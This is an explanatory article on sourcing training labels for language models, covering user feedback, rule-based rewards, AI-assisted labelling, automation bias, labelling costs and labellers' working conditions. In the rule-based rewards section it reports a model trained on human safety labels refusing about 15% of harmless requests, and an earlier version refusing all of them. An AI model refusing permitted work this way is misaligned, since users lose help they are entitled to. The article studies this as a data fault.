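Settings that let users opt out of sharing their chats for training affect the data as well as users' privacy. People who discuss their health or legal troubles may be more likely to opt out, in which case a developer will see fewer of the chats where a bad answer could do the most harm. The developer may then have to pay people to write prompts on those subjects.

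People disagree about whether users understand what they have agreed to. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. Constantin argues that, under a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, OpenAI must inform users when it collects a chat, whether or not the contractors can identify anyone.

Two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Another proposed class action, filed in October, accuses the company of training on children's data without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). A clear notice beside the rating buttons would be a cheap way to avoid some of these disputes.

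### How much user feedback helps

Research on users' comments has produced mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfactory answer, which suggests that the complaints were usually justified. Training on feedback raised scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder test. Having a strong model rewrite a weak model's answer using the feedback wasn't necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch.

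Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that poor evaluation hides much of the benefit of feedback. They tested whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, without training any models on it. In one part of the study, they planted 2,000 errors in good answers and used an AI model to write feedback. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only inactive ones. The other part used 1,000 cases of feedback from real chats.

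| Model revising the answer | Type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted error | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted error | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Complaint in a real chat | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Complaint in a real chat | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then used another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a judge to compare the revisions without seeing the feedback. In the real chats where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless.

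The results for real chats are less certain than those for planted errors. An AI model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts matched human ones well for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real chats (kappa 0.24). In addition, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user asked, and users can be wrong. If a user insists that a correct date is mistaken, a model that changes the date counts as successful even though it has made the answer worse. Planted errors avoid this problem because the feedback about them is meant to be true.

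### User signals and paid judgements

| | User signals | Paid judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost free to collect, but the developer must filter them and remove personal data | The developer pays for each one, and Lily's reviewers reportedly earn over $50 an hour |
| Coverage | Huge numbers of real requests, but only from people who react and share their chats | Far fewer items, but the developer chooses them |
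| Reliability | Users know what they wanted, but may reward flattery or miss errors | Labellers follow a standard and the developer can check their work, but they may misread the request |

A thumbs down is probably safer to use than a thumbs up. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer. A developer could sensibly use negative ratings to help choose chats for paid review. At $50 an hour and ten minutes per chat, reviewing 2,000 chats would cost about $17,000 in wages. The reviewers could separate real faults from personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe, and the developer would train on their judgements instead of the raw ratings.

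Users are a better authority on taste, such as how long an answer should be or whether they like bullet points, because no expert can say which style a user ought to prefer. Single choices are noisy, but a product can collect thousands of them. It still makes sense to check the facts separately, because people may choose the better-looking answer without noticing that it is wrong.

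## Dividing the work between people and AI labellers

AI models can also label data, often for much less than people charge. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared prices for labelling opinions about particular features, such as a restaurant's service. Three crowdworkers' labels for one example cost about £0.41 in total. Running a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents. The saving depends on whether a cheap model is good enough for the task.

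There are four main ways to divide the work, and many projects combine them.

| Division | What people do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and people correct | Check every label | They accept wrong suggestions |
| AI labels and people audit | Check a sample | Mistakes outside the sample remain |
| People label only what AI finds hard | Label the items a model is likely to get wrong | Confident mistakes never reach them |
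| People write rules and AI applies them | Write the rules and test the model's use of them | The rules leave something out |

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of the last division, a method developed at OpenAI for teaching a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. Human labellers fill gaps in vague instructions with their own assumptions, and the researchers wanted to avoid this. In one experiment, some labellers ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

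The method works as follows:

1. Researchers split the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. They write rules that state which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A request for malware should get a brief refusal, for example, and a harmless request should get help.
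3. They label 518 answers by hand, marking whether each proposition is true, and adjust the prompts for a model grader until its verdicts match theirs closely.
4. A model writes four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the researchers fit weights that put the answers in the right order.
5. During reinforcement learning, the weighted verdicts are an extra reward, on top of the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

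In symbols,

total reward = r(x, y) + Σ w_i × φ_i(x, y)

where r is the helpfulness score, φ_i is the grader's probability that proposition i is true, and w_i is its weight. Some of the φ terms are instead probabilities that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal". To fit the weights, the researchers minimise this loss over pairs of answers:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better one)

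The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. Suppose a user asks for malware. The scores and weights below are invented, and the grader is certain of every verdict.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Apologises (+1) | Refuses (+3) | Judgemental (−2.5) | Complies (−4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 6 |
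| Refusal with a lecture | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Working malware | 6 | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The helpfulness score alone would give the malware the highest reward. The extra terms reverse the order, with each answer more than a point ahead of the next.

Mu and colleagues compared three models. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without seeing which model had written them.

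| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the first two columns with equal weight. The model trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it had a lower F1 score because it refused about 15% of harmless requests. A developer who worries more about dangerous answers than unnecessary refusals might still choose it.

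The human data also had a fault that better instructions could have prevented. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data included a low-rated refusal. The team added more low-rated refusals and retrained the model, and the table shows the improved version. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how the team collected the human data rather than a general weakness of human labels.

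Changing a rule takes little work with this method. Researchers edit the grader's prompt, check it against the hand-labelled answers and refit the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The new rule then applies to every answer the grader grades. A new proposition may also need some new hand-labelled answers. With human comparisons, the team has to explain the change to labellers and may have to discard old data or collect it again. Either way, the chatbot needs another round of training.

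However, the grader has to be capable. The largest one judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, but the next largest judged only 74.8% correctly. Kim and colleagues also dropped small models from their main experiments, partly because these followed revised guidelines unreliably. Mu and colleagues add that rules suit qualities that are easy to state. For essays, they suggest forbidding slang with a rule and judging coherence through human comparisons.

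A long list of rules can be slow to apply. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, began with 100 safety rules and trained a model to pick five for each pair of answers, favouring relevant rules on which the two answers differed most. Their reward model had the top safety score on RewardBench, a public test, in January 2025. GPT-4 drafted the rules, so a developer who copied this approach would still need people to decide whether the rules were the right ones.

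### Sending people the likely mistakes

If people are to label only what AI finds hard, the developer has to find the AI's likely mistakes without knowing the correct labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried this on two public sets of preference comparisons, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. GPT-4o first labelled every pair. The researchers trained a reward model on its labels and calculated, for each pair,

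gap = score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

A reward model mostly learns patterns that many of its training labels share. A large positive gap suggests that a label fits those patterns, while a gap near or below zero suggests that the label is wrong. The researchers reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and asked people to label the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

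Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the summary pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

How the team used the human labels also mattered. In a separate test on chatbot answers, the full method included each human label four times in the training data and left out many doubtful AI labels. This raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without these two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A few corrections can easily have little effect when thousands of mistakes remain in the training data.

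The human labels in these tests came from the original datasets, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those datasets' labellers. They don't show whether the labellers were right.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measures the work saved more directly, using medical records. A model sorted patients' treatments into first-line, second-line and later courses. Clinicians then corrected the model's sorting for the patients that a selection method picked out. The table shows how many of the 136 patients they had to review before errors fell to 5%.

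| How the team chose patients | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 63 (46%) |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 84 (62%) |
| At random | 112 (82%) |

The figure for random review implies that the model was wrong about roughly a quarter of the patients. A perfect selection method would have required reviewing only about a fifth of the patients, so selection could still be improved a lot.

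The usual approach is to have people review only the items on which the model has low confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which this cut costs by 50% to 96%. But reviewers then miss the errors a model makes with high confidence, and training on AI labels can make these more common. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. Three of the four classifiers did better with $29 of labels from a GPT model than with $316 of human labels. The share of errors made with more than 90% confidence was 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels, 11% to 30% for those trained on the GPT labels, and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from another model, Qwen.

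### Random expert review

Random checks can catch confident mistakes because they don't depend on the model's own scores. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, use them to decide how many AI labels to accept. Their method is for identifying types of cell in images of tissue. The cells arrive in batches of about 500:

1. An AI model scores every possible type for each cell, and the types that score above a cut-off become the candidates.
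2. An expert labels a random 10% of the batch.
3. Among the other cells, those with a single candidate keep the AI's label. If a cell has no candidates, it gets the highest-scoring type. If it has several, an expert can choose between them later.
4. The expert's labels show how often the true type was missing from the candidates, and the method adjusts the cut-offs for the next batch.

Each cell type has its own level, which controls how strict its cut-off is. With a target error of 10%, every expert-labelled cell of that type changes the level as follows:

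new level = old level + step size × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the true type was missing from the candidates and 0 otherwise. One miss lowers the level by as much as nine successes raise it, so the level settles where about one cell in ten is a miss. If the model gets worse, misses become more common and the cut-off loosens. More cells then have several candidates, so fewer AI labels go through unchecked.

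Because the sample is random, its errors are representative of those in the cells nobody checked, even when the tissue changes across a slide. In the lung images, up to 70% of cells went without expert review. In the pancreas images, experts reviewed almost all the endocrine cells, which make up only 2% of the cells and which the model identified less reliably.

The 10% target is less strict than it sounds because it applies only in the long run and counts wrong AI labels as a share of all cells outside the random sample, including those left for experts. Out of 1,000 cells, 900 are outside the sample, so the target allows 90 wrong AI labels. If the method accepts 700 AI labels, up to 13% of them could be wrong, and if it accepts only 200, up to 45% could be.

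The main tests used labels based on gene activity in place of an expert's labels. A smaller test used 1,374 cells that a trained annotator had labelled in 37 rounds, and errors stayed close to the target. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the method during live labelling. The method would also suit a threat filter, as long as the team picked the random comments before looking at the model's scores.

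### Human labels as examples for AI

Human labels can also show a model how to label other items. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a fairly small set of human-checked comparisons to help select 26 million pairs for training reward models. They looked for human-labelled pairs that the current reward model got wrong, then found similar pairs in a large unchecked pool. AI models labelled those pairs after seeing comparable human-labelled examples.

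In a test of one round, checking the data with AI alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human checking. Giving the AI similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points to the AI-only gain, and this method is much cheaper than human checking to extend to millions of pairs.

Labellers also needed good tools. In a separate test, those who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had AI-written notes on each pair, search engines and AI assistants, and who followed a strict checking procedure, improved it by 3.2 points. This second group had to make the final decision themselves. AI help therefore seems useful for checking facts or running code, rather than for choosing the label.

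Experts can improve the labelling instructions in a similar way. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave experts the cases on which several models disagreed, and used their answers to help a model revise the instructions. The revised instructions worked better than ones experts had written by hand. Having experts edit the model's revisions directly seemed a poorer use of their time.

### When people follow the model

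A common objection to having people correct AI drafts is that they accept too many of the drafts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Only some of the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each quote.

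Without suggestions, the majority of labellers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI. They felt more confident but didn't work faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

Labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions would be a poor test of GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.79 against those labels but 0.47 against the independent ones. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data came up 4 times in the independent labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

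The effort of making corrections can also discourage people from correcting an AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI had taken from tables of emissions. They corrected significantly fewer mistakes when they had to enter the right figure than when they only had to mark the AI's figure as wrong. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while those with a negative view rejected more figures that were already right. This appears to be the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A developer could reduce the effect of the extra effort by paying for the time it takes, or by having one person mark errors and another fix them.

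Highlighting doubtful labels has a similar risk. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), reviewers who could see the model's uncertainty about each outlined object edited low-uncertainty outlines less often than reviewers who could not. This saves time if the uncertainty scores are accurate, but if they aren't, it draws reviewers' attention away from outlines that contain mistakes.

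One reply is that much of this evidence comes from people who know little about the task or have little reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four studies without bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did this, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. This is encouraging for a developer who employs specialists, though weaker bias could still matter across thousands of labels.

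Task design can also help. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows people two conflicting AI answers, so they can't simply approve the only suggestion. Reference labels need more protection, so it makes sense to collect them before anyone sees the model's answer. Otherwise, as *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) explains, the reference labels can miss the same disease as the model, and a labeller who spots it loses marks while one who trusts the model gets full credit.

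### Mistakes that models share

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent labels. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, but neither model scored above 0.47 against independent human labels. *TaP* (2025) found that models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 preference comparisons, while people agreed with each other on about 80%. The models' higher agreement could mean that they label more carefully or that they share the same habits.

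Suppose two models label 50,000 comments for the threat filter and disagree on 5,000. If human labels cost $0.60 each, having people label only the disputed comments costs $3,000, compared with $30,000 for all of them. But if both models are wrong on 4% of the comments they agree about, 1,800 mistakes remain. To detect this, the team can have people label a random sample of 500 agreed comments without seeing the models' answers. This costs another $300 and would estimate the 4% error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. If most of the mistakes involve the same slang, the team can search for that slang and relabel the comments that contain it.

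Human labellers also make the same mistakes as each other, as the earlier calculations on majority votes showed. Their labels are still a useful check because their shared mistakes often differ from the models'.

### Preferences and other labels that developers still buy

A model can predict which answer people would prefer, but its prediction isn't itself a human preference. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such predictions could replace people in research. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with crowdworkers 65% of the time. They also lacked the variation in human choices, so training models on them led to different results than training on human labels. The researchers therefore created 13 simulated labellers and reversed 25% of their choices at random.

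The simulated labels cost about $6 per 1,000, roughly a fiftieth of the price of human ones. When the team used them to compare training methods, the ranking almost matched the one from human feedback, with a correlation of 0.98. Simulated preferences can therefore be good enough for choosing a training method. But adding random noise only imitates how often people disagree, and can't show what a particular group of people wants.

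Newer models predict human preferences better than older ones. In *TaP*, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and sometimes more often. This is a good reason to use models for ordinary comparisons, after checking a sample of their choices against human ones. The case is weaker where tastes are changing or groups of users differ, because a model may reproduce older or more common opinions.

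Developers and researchers still buy human labels for several kinds of work. OpenAI pays Project Lily's contractors to judge tone in real chats, and NVIDIA paid for human comparisons in science, code and many languages. For that dataset, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of responses independently and kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. Liu and colleagues needed human labels to guide and test their AI labellers, and audits also require them.

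People are also useful when a label depends on the social situation. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot correctly applies or ignores a user's saved preferences depending on the situation. For example, a liking for unusual formatting might not suit a formal letter. An initial attempt with AI labels gave inconsistent results, so three people labelled each case. The test includes only the cases on which all three agreed, so it leaves out situations where people disagree about what is appropriate.

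## Budgeting, contracts and working conditions

An hourly rate is a poor guide to what human labels will cost. If a developer orders 10,000 preference comparisons, each takes six minutes, and labellers earn $40 an hour, labellers' pay comes to $4 per comparison, or $40,000 in total. Checking and training add more than half again, bringing the bill to over $60,000.

### The cost of a usable comparison

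| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 10,000 comparisons × 6 minutes at $40 an hour | $40,000 |
| Second labels for 20% | 2,000 comparisons × 6 minutes at $40 an hour | $8,000 |
| Review of 10% | 1,000 comparisons × 6 minutes at $60 an hour | $6,000 |
| Training | 50 people × 4 hours at $40 an hour | $8,000 |
| Total | | $62,000 |

Some of the comparisons will be too poor to use. If the developer discards 15%, it has 8,500 left, and each costs $62,000 / 8,500, or about $7.29. The next table shows how that figure changes when one assumption rises by half and the others stay the same.

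| Change | Cost per usable comparison |
|---|---|
| Labellers' pay rises from $40 to $60 an hour | $10.59 |
| Each comparison takes 9 minutes instead of 6 | $10.47 |
| The developer discards 22.5% instead of 15% | $8.00 |
| 30% get a second label instead of 20% | $7.76 |
| Training takes 6 hours instead of 4 | $7.76 |
| Reviewers check 15% instead of 10% | $7.65 |

Pay and time matter most because they affect almost every line of the budget. The developer knows the pay in advance but has to measure the time in a pilot. The discard rate matters less in this table, but in practice it can change by much more than half. Discarding 42% of the comparisons would raise the cost about as much as raising pay to $60.

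Training a team costs the same however many comparisons it labels. If the same 50 people labelled only 1,000, each usable comparison would cost $15.76. Ten people could label all 10,000 for $6.54 per usable comparison, but each would need to work about 120 hours instead of 24, and the data would reflect fewer people's views. Two extra hours of training for all 50 people would cost $4,000 and would pay for itself if the discard rate fell from 15% to about 9.5%. This calculation leaves out mistakes that the extra training could prevent and that no reviewer would have caught.

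The budget also omits the instructions, the software, the managers and the vendor's fee. A fee of 30% would raise the cost to $9.48.

Simpler comparisons can be much cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-labelled pair for Skywork-Reward-V2 cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the price understates the work. Fewer than 20 labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort took about nine months.

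### More items or more labels per item

The $8,000 for second labels could buy 2,000 new comparisons instead. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis ran the classic test of this choice in *Get Another Label?* (2008). They took 12 datasets with known labels and flipped some of the labels at random, so that each simulated label was right with probability p. They used the same number of labels either to label new items or to relabel items they already had, combining the repeat labels by majority vote. They then trained simple models on the results.

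One of the datasets was the collection of edible and poisonous mushrooms mentioned earlier. When labels were right 60% of the time and the model already had 100 mushrooms, getting more labels for the same mushrooms improved it more than adding new ones. Adding new mushrooms helped more when labels were right 80% of the time and the model had only 50. A label that is right 60% of the time is little better than a coin toss, so cleaning up the existing labels helps a lot. When labels are more accurate and examples are few, the model gains more from new examples.

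A developer can roughly estimate p from agreement. If there are two possible answers and labellers make mistakes independently, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a probability p of about 0.84 that a labeller picks the better response. That favours collecting new comparisons over relabelling existing ones, at least while the dataset is small, although the formula for p treats every difference of taste as a mistake.

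The cost of the item itself also matters:

total cost = number of items × (cost of an unlabelled item + labels per item × cost of a label)

For ordinary comparisons, a model can write two answers for very little money, so labels are most of the cost. Sheng and colleagues also tested a case where an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label. An item with five labels then cost 8 units and an item with one label cost 4, so the same budget bought half as many items with five labels. When labels were right 60% of the time, five labels per item still gave better models on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

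Expert work is often like this second case. If a lawyer spends five hours writing a task and its rubric, a colleague's half-hour check costs a tenth as much as writing another task.

Repeat labels are more useful when the developer chooses which items get them. In a further test, Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels and then calculated two scores for it. The first was the chance that the majority label was wrong, based only on the votes, which is about 6% for a vote of three to none and 31% for two to one. The second was a model's uncertainty about the item. They multiplied the two scores, took the square root, and bought more labels for the items with the highest results.

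| How the researchers chose items for more labels | Average accuracy of the trained models |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.7% |
| Doubtful votes | 76.4% |
| Unsure model | 78.8% |
| Both | 79.5% |

A cruder rule, which sent the items with the most evenly split votes for relabelling, did badly. It kept buying labels for the same few items and never returned to items on which all the labellers had made the same mistake.

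These experiments used simulated labellers who made mistakes independently and found every item equally hard. Real labellers share mistakes, which makes repeat labels less valuable. But *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) used labels from real crowdworkers and also found that relabelling chosen texts several times tended to work better than relying on the single best labeller.

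Other recent work suggests that the value of repeat labels falls quickly. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three collections of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each remark. They measured how well a model could predict one person's label from the others'. The second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

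*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways of distributing a fixed number of labels across queries to train a search model. The model ranked relevant results higher when every query had one label than when a quarter of the queries had four each. An AI model supplied the labels, so the result is weak evidence about careless human labellers.

Test sets may need a different balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items could make a comparison between two models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings from one rating per document than from two ratings on half as many documents. These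 results don't directly conflict, because the second study only compared one rating per document with two.

The best number of ratings per item also depends on whether the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these habits raised the best number from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on another dataset.

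A developer who wants several labels per item can often stop early. If the plan is three labels, each right 80% of the time, the first two labellers will agree on 68% of items. A third label can't change the majority on those items, so skipping it saves 23% of the cost without changing any results. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a policy that stops when another label is unlikely to matter. The policy cut costs by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

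For training data, it usually makes sense to buy one label for most items and a second for a random sample, to measure agreement between labellers. Further labels can go to items that labellers are unsure about and the model predicts with low confidence.

More data doesn't always produce a better model. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons to their human-checked starting set, their reward model barely improved.

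### Contracts with vendors

A first contract with a vendor can be rushed. Lambert gives an example of a small contract, about $500,000 for six weekly batches. At $7.29 per usable comparison, it would buy roughly 69,000 of them.

The early batches are usually the most wasteful. If the developer discards half of the first two batches and 5% of the other four, it loses 20% overall, and the cost per usable comparison rises to $7.75.

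Vendors have a limited supply of good labellers, and Lambert says they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Vendors may offer a discount on the first batches to win a customer. Developers need to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. A developer who decides to collect the data a month later may not be able to move the contract, because the vendor has already assigned the labellers elsewhere.

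The developer therefore needs to have its training code, its tests and a plan for using the results ready before the first delivery. Otherwise batches will arrive while the team is still preparing, and the comparisons can go out of date within a month, as Meta's did. A team that takes three weeks to prepare will also have received half of its $500,000 order before it can tell the vendor about any problems.

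Lambert expects even experienced teams to waste some money on data, and treats this as a normal cost of the business. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. Buying demonstrations is less rushed.

Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid customers from open-sourcing what they make from the data. Before signing, a developer should agree with the vendor on what counts as a usable comparison, who pays for rejected ones, and what the developer may publish.

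The contract should also set a price for changes. Dzieza's March 2026 feature for The Verge describes what can happen without one. An AI company finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for data from chemists. The vendor delivers a batch and pauses the job while the company tests it. The company then asks for something slightly different, which takes longer per task than the vendor had allowed for. The vendor either cuts the labellers' pay or pushes them to work faster.

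Suppose a vendor has quoted for six minutes per comparison, and a new question raises the time to eight. Labelling 10,000 comparisons once then takes 1,333 hours instead of 1,000. If the labelling budget stays at $40,000, pay has to fall from $40 to $30 an hour. A developer that wants the new question answered properly should expect to add $13,333 to the budget, which keeps pay at $40 an hour.

### What labellers earn

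Pay varies widely with the type of work. Many of the highest figures come from job listings, such as those in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from November 2025.

| Work | Pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers labelling opinions in text | About £0.14 per label | 2026 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
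| US data workers in a union survey | Median of $15 an hour | 2025 | Communications Workers of America |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor | $21 an hour, later $16 | November 2025 | Dzieza |
| Judging answers to real ChatGPT prompts | Over $50 an hour | September 2026 | Cox |
| Mercor roles such as medical secretary, film director and private detective | $20 to $185 an hour | November 2025 | Slashdot |
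| Civil rights attorneys | $400 an hour | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, through Surge AI | Up to $1,000 an hour | November 2025 | Slashdot |

An advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work are available. According to Slashdot's summary, Mercor pays its professionals more than $1.5 million a day. Mercor says about 30,000 people work through its platform each week, so the average would be roughly $350 per person per week. This is an estimate, because the two figures come from different months, but it suggests that few people earn hundreds of dollars an hour for many hours a week.

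Unpaid waiting also lowers the real hourly rate. In the union survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A labeller who works the survey's median of 29 paid hours at $15 earns $435 a week. If the same person also waits eight hours without pay, the real rate falls to $11.76 an hour.

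### Working conditions and the data

Poor conditions could plausibly lead to poor labels, but most of the evidence is testimony. It comes mainly from the union survey that the advocacy group TechEquity helped to run, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues' observations of Indian labelling centres, and Dzieza's interviews. None of these projects compared the accuracy of labels made under better and worse conditions.

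Two experiments described earlier, one on paying a bonus for fooling a model and one on the effort of correcting an AI's mistakes, show that pay and workload can change the data. Neither tested the effects of low wages, unpaid training or sudden dismissals.

**Unpaid training and reading.** If the developer in the worked budget didn't pay for training, each usable comparison would cost $6.35 instead of $7.29. Each labeller would spend 28 hours on the project but be paid for 24, which would lower their real wage from $40 to about $34 an hour. They would also have a reason to rush through the training.

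Something similar happens when labellers lose money by reading instructions. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris worked for Mercor, which used software to track his computer use to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris was afraid of losing the job, so he switched the software off while reading instructions and worked for free when he went over the target time.

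Underreporting time also makes the developer's records inaccurate. If a comparison takes nine minutes but labellers record only six, the developer will think its time target is realistic and may set the next one even lower.

**Time pressure.** A retail expert whose job was to write requests that would defeat a chatbot told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write the requests, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The client, who had paid for a person's expertise, got work partly written by AI. One account can't show how often this happens, but it links a shorter deadline to a specific fault in the data.

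The Indian centres show a less dramatic effect. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that clients control the work so closely, through counts of tasks, hours and errors, that labellers have little room for judgement. They worry that labellers end up behaving more like machines, so models have less to learn from them. For example, a colleague advised one labeller to skip a doubtful product to protect the team's accuracy figure. If everyone did this, the finished data would look accurate but contain few of the hard cases that the model needs.

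**Unclear scoring.** Labellers on Surge AI's platform can log in, find no tasks and never learn why. One man, who taught voice models to respond with appropriate feeling, wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped. At Mercor, a worker named Chris saw colleagues mention that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task, and they were gone the next day. Whatever the reason, other labellers are likely to conclude that speed matters more than accuracy.

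Managers can add to the confusion. Several of Dzieza's interviewees complained of contradictory instructions, and Chris said that a request for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". If labellers each use their own judgement, they will apply different standards, as people given the short definition did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

**Projects can pause suddenly.** A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a project that paused two days later and ended within the week. Ruth Fowler worked on seven projects across four platforms in three months, according to the essay that Longreads excerpted.

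Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". A spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. This is partly right, since AI companies often don't know what data they need until they have tested the previous batch. A senior employee at another data company said that vendors get little warning either. The union survey also found that workers value the flexibility, and one playwright told Dzieza about earning $10,000 a month.

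Irregular work damages the data even when workers have been warned about it. When tasks appear without notice and run out quickly, people compete to finish as many as they can. Katya described colleagues jumping on new tasks "like piranhas". A vendor could reduce the rush by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each person.

**Lost experience.** In November 2025, Mercor ended the Instagram project, where about 5,000 people were earning $21 an hour. It invited them to a new project that workers described as the same job at $16 an hour. The new chat workspace had no team leads or help channel, and people couldn't message each other directly. Some asked whether they had to repeat their assessments.

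If the developer in the worked example cut labellers' pay from $40 to $30, the total would fall to $48,000, or $5.65 per usable comparison. If half the labellers then left and the developer had to train 25 replacements, the total would be $51,000. The cut would still save money unless the discard rate rose from 15% to about 30%. But that calculation counts only the bad comparisons that somebody notices. New labellers will also make mistakes that nobody catches, and the model will be trained on those.

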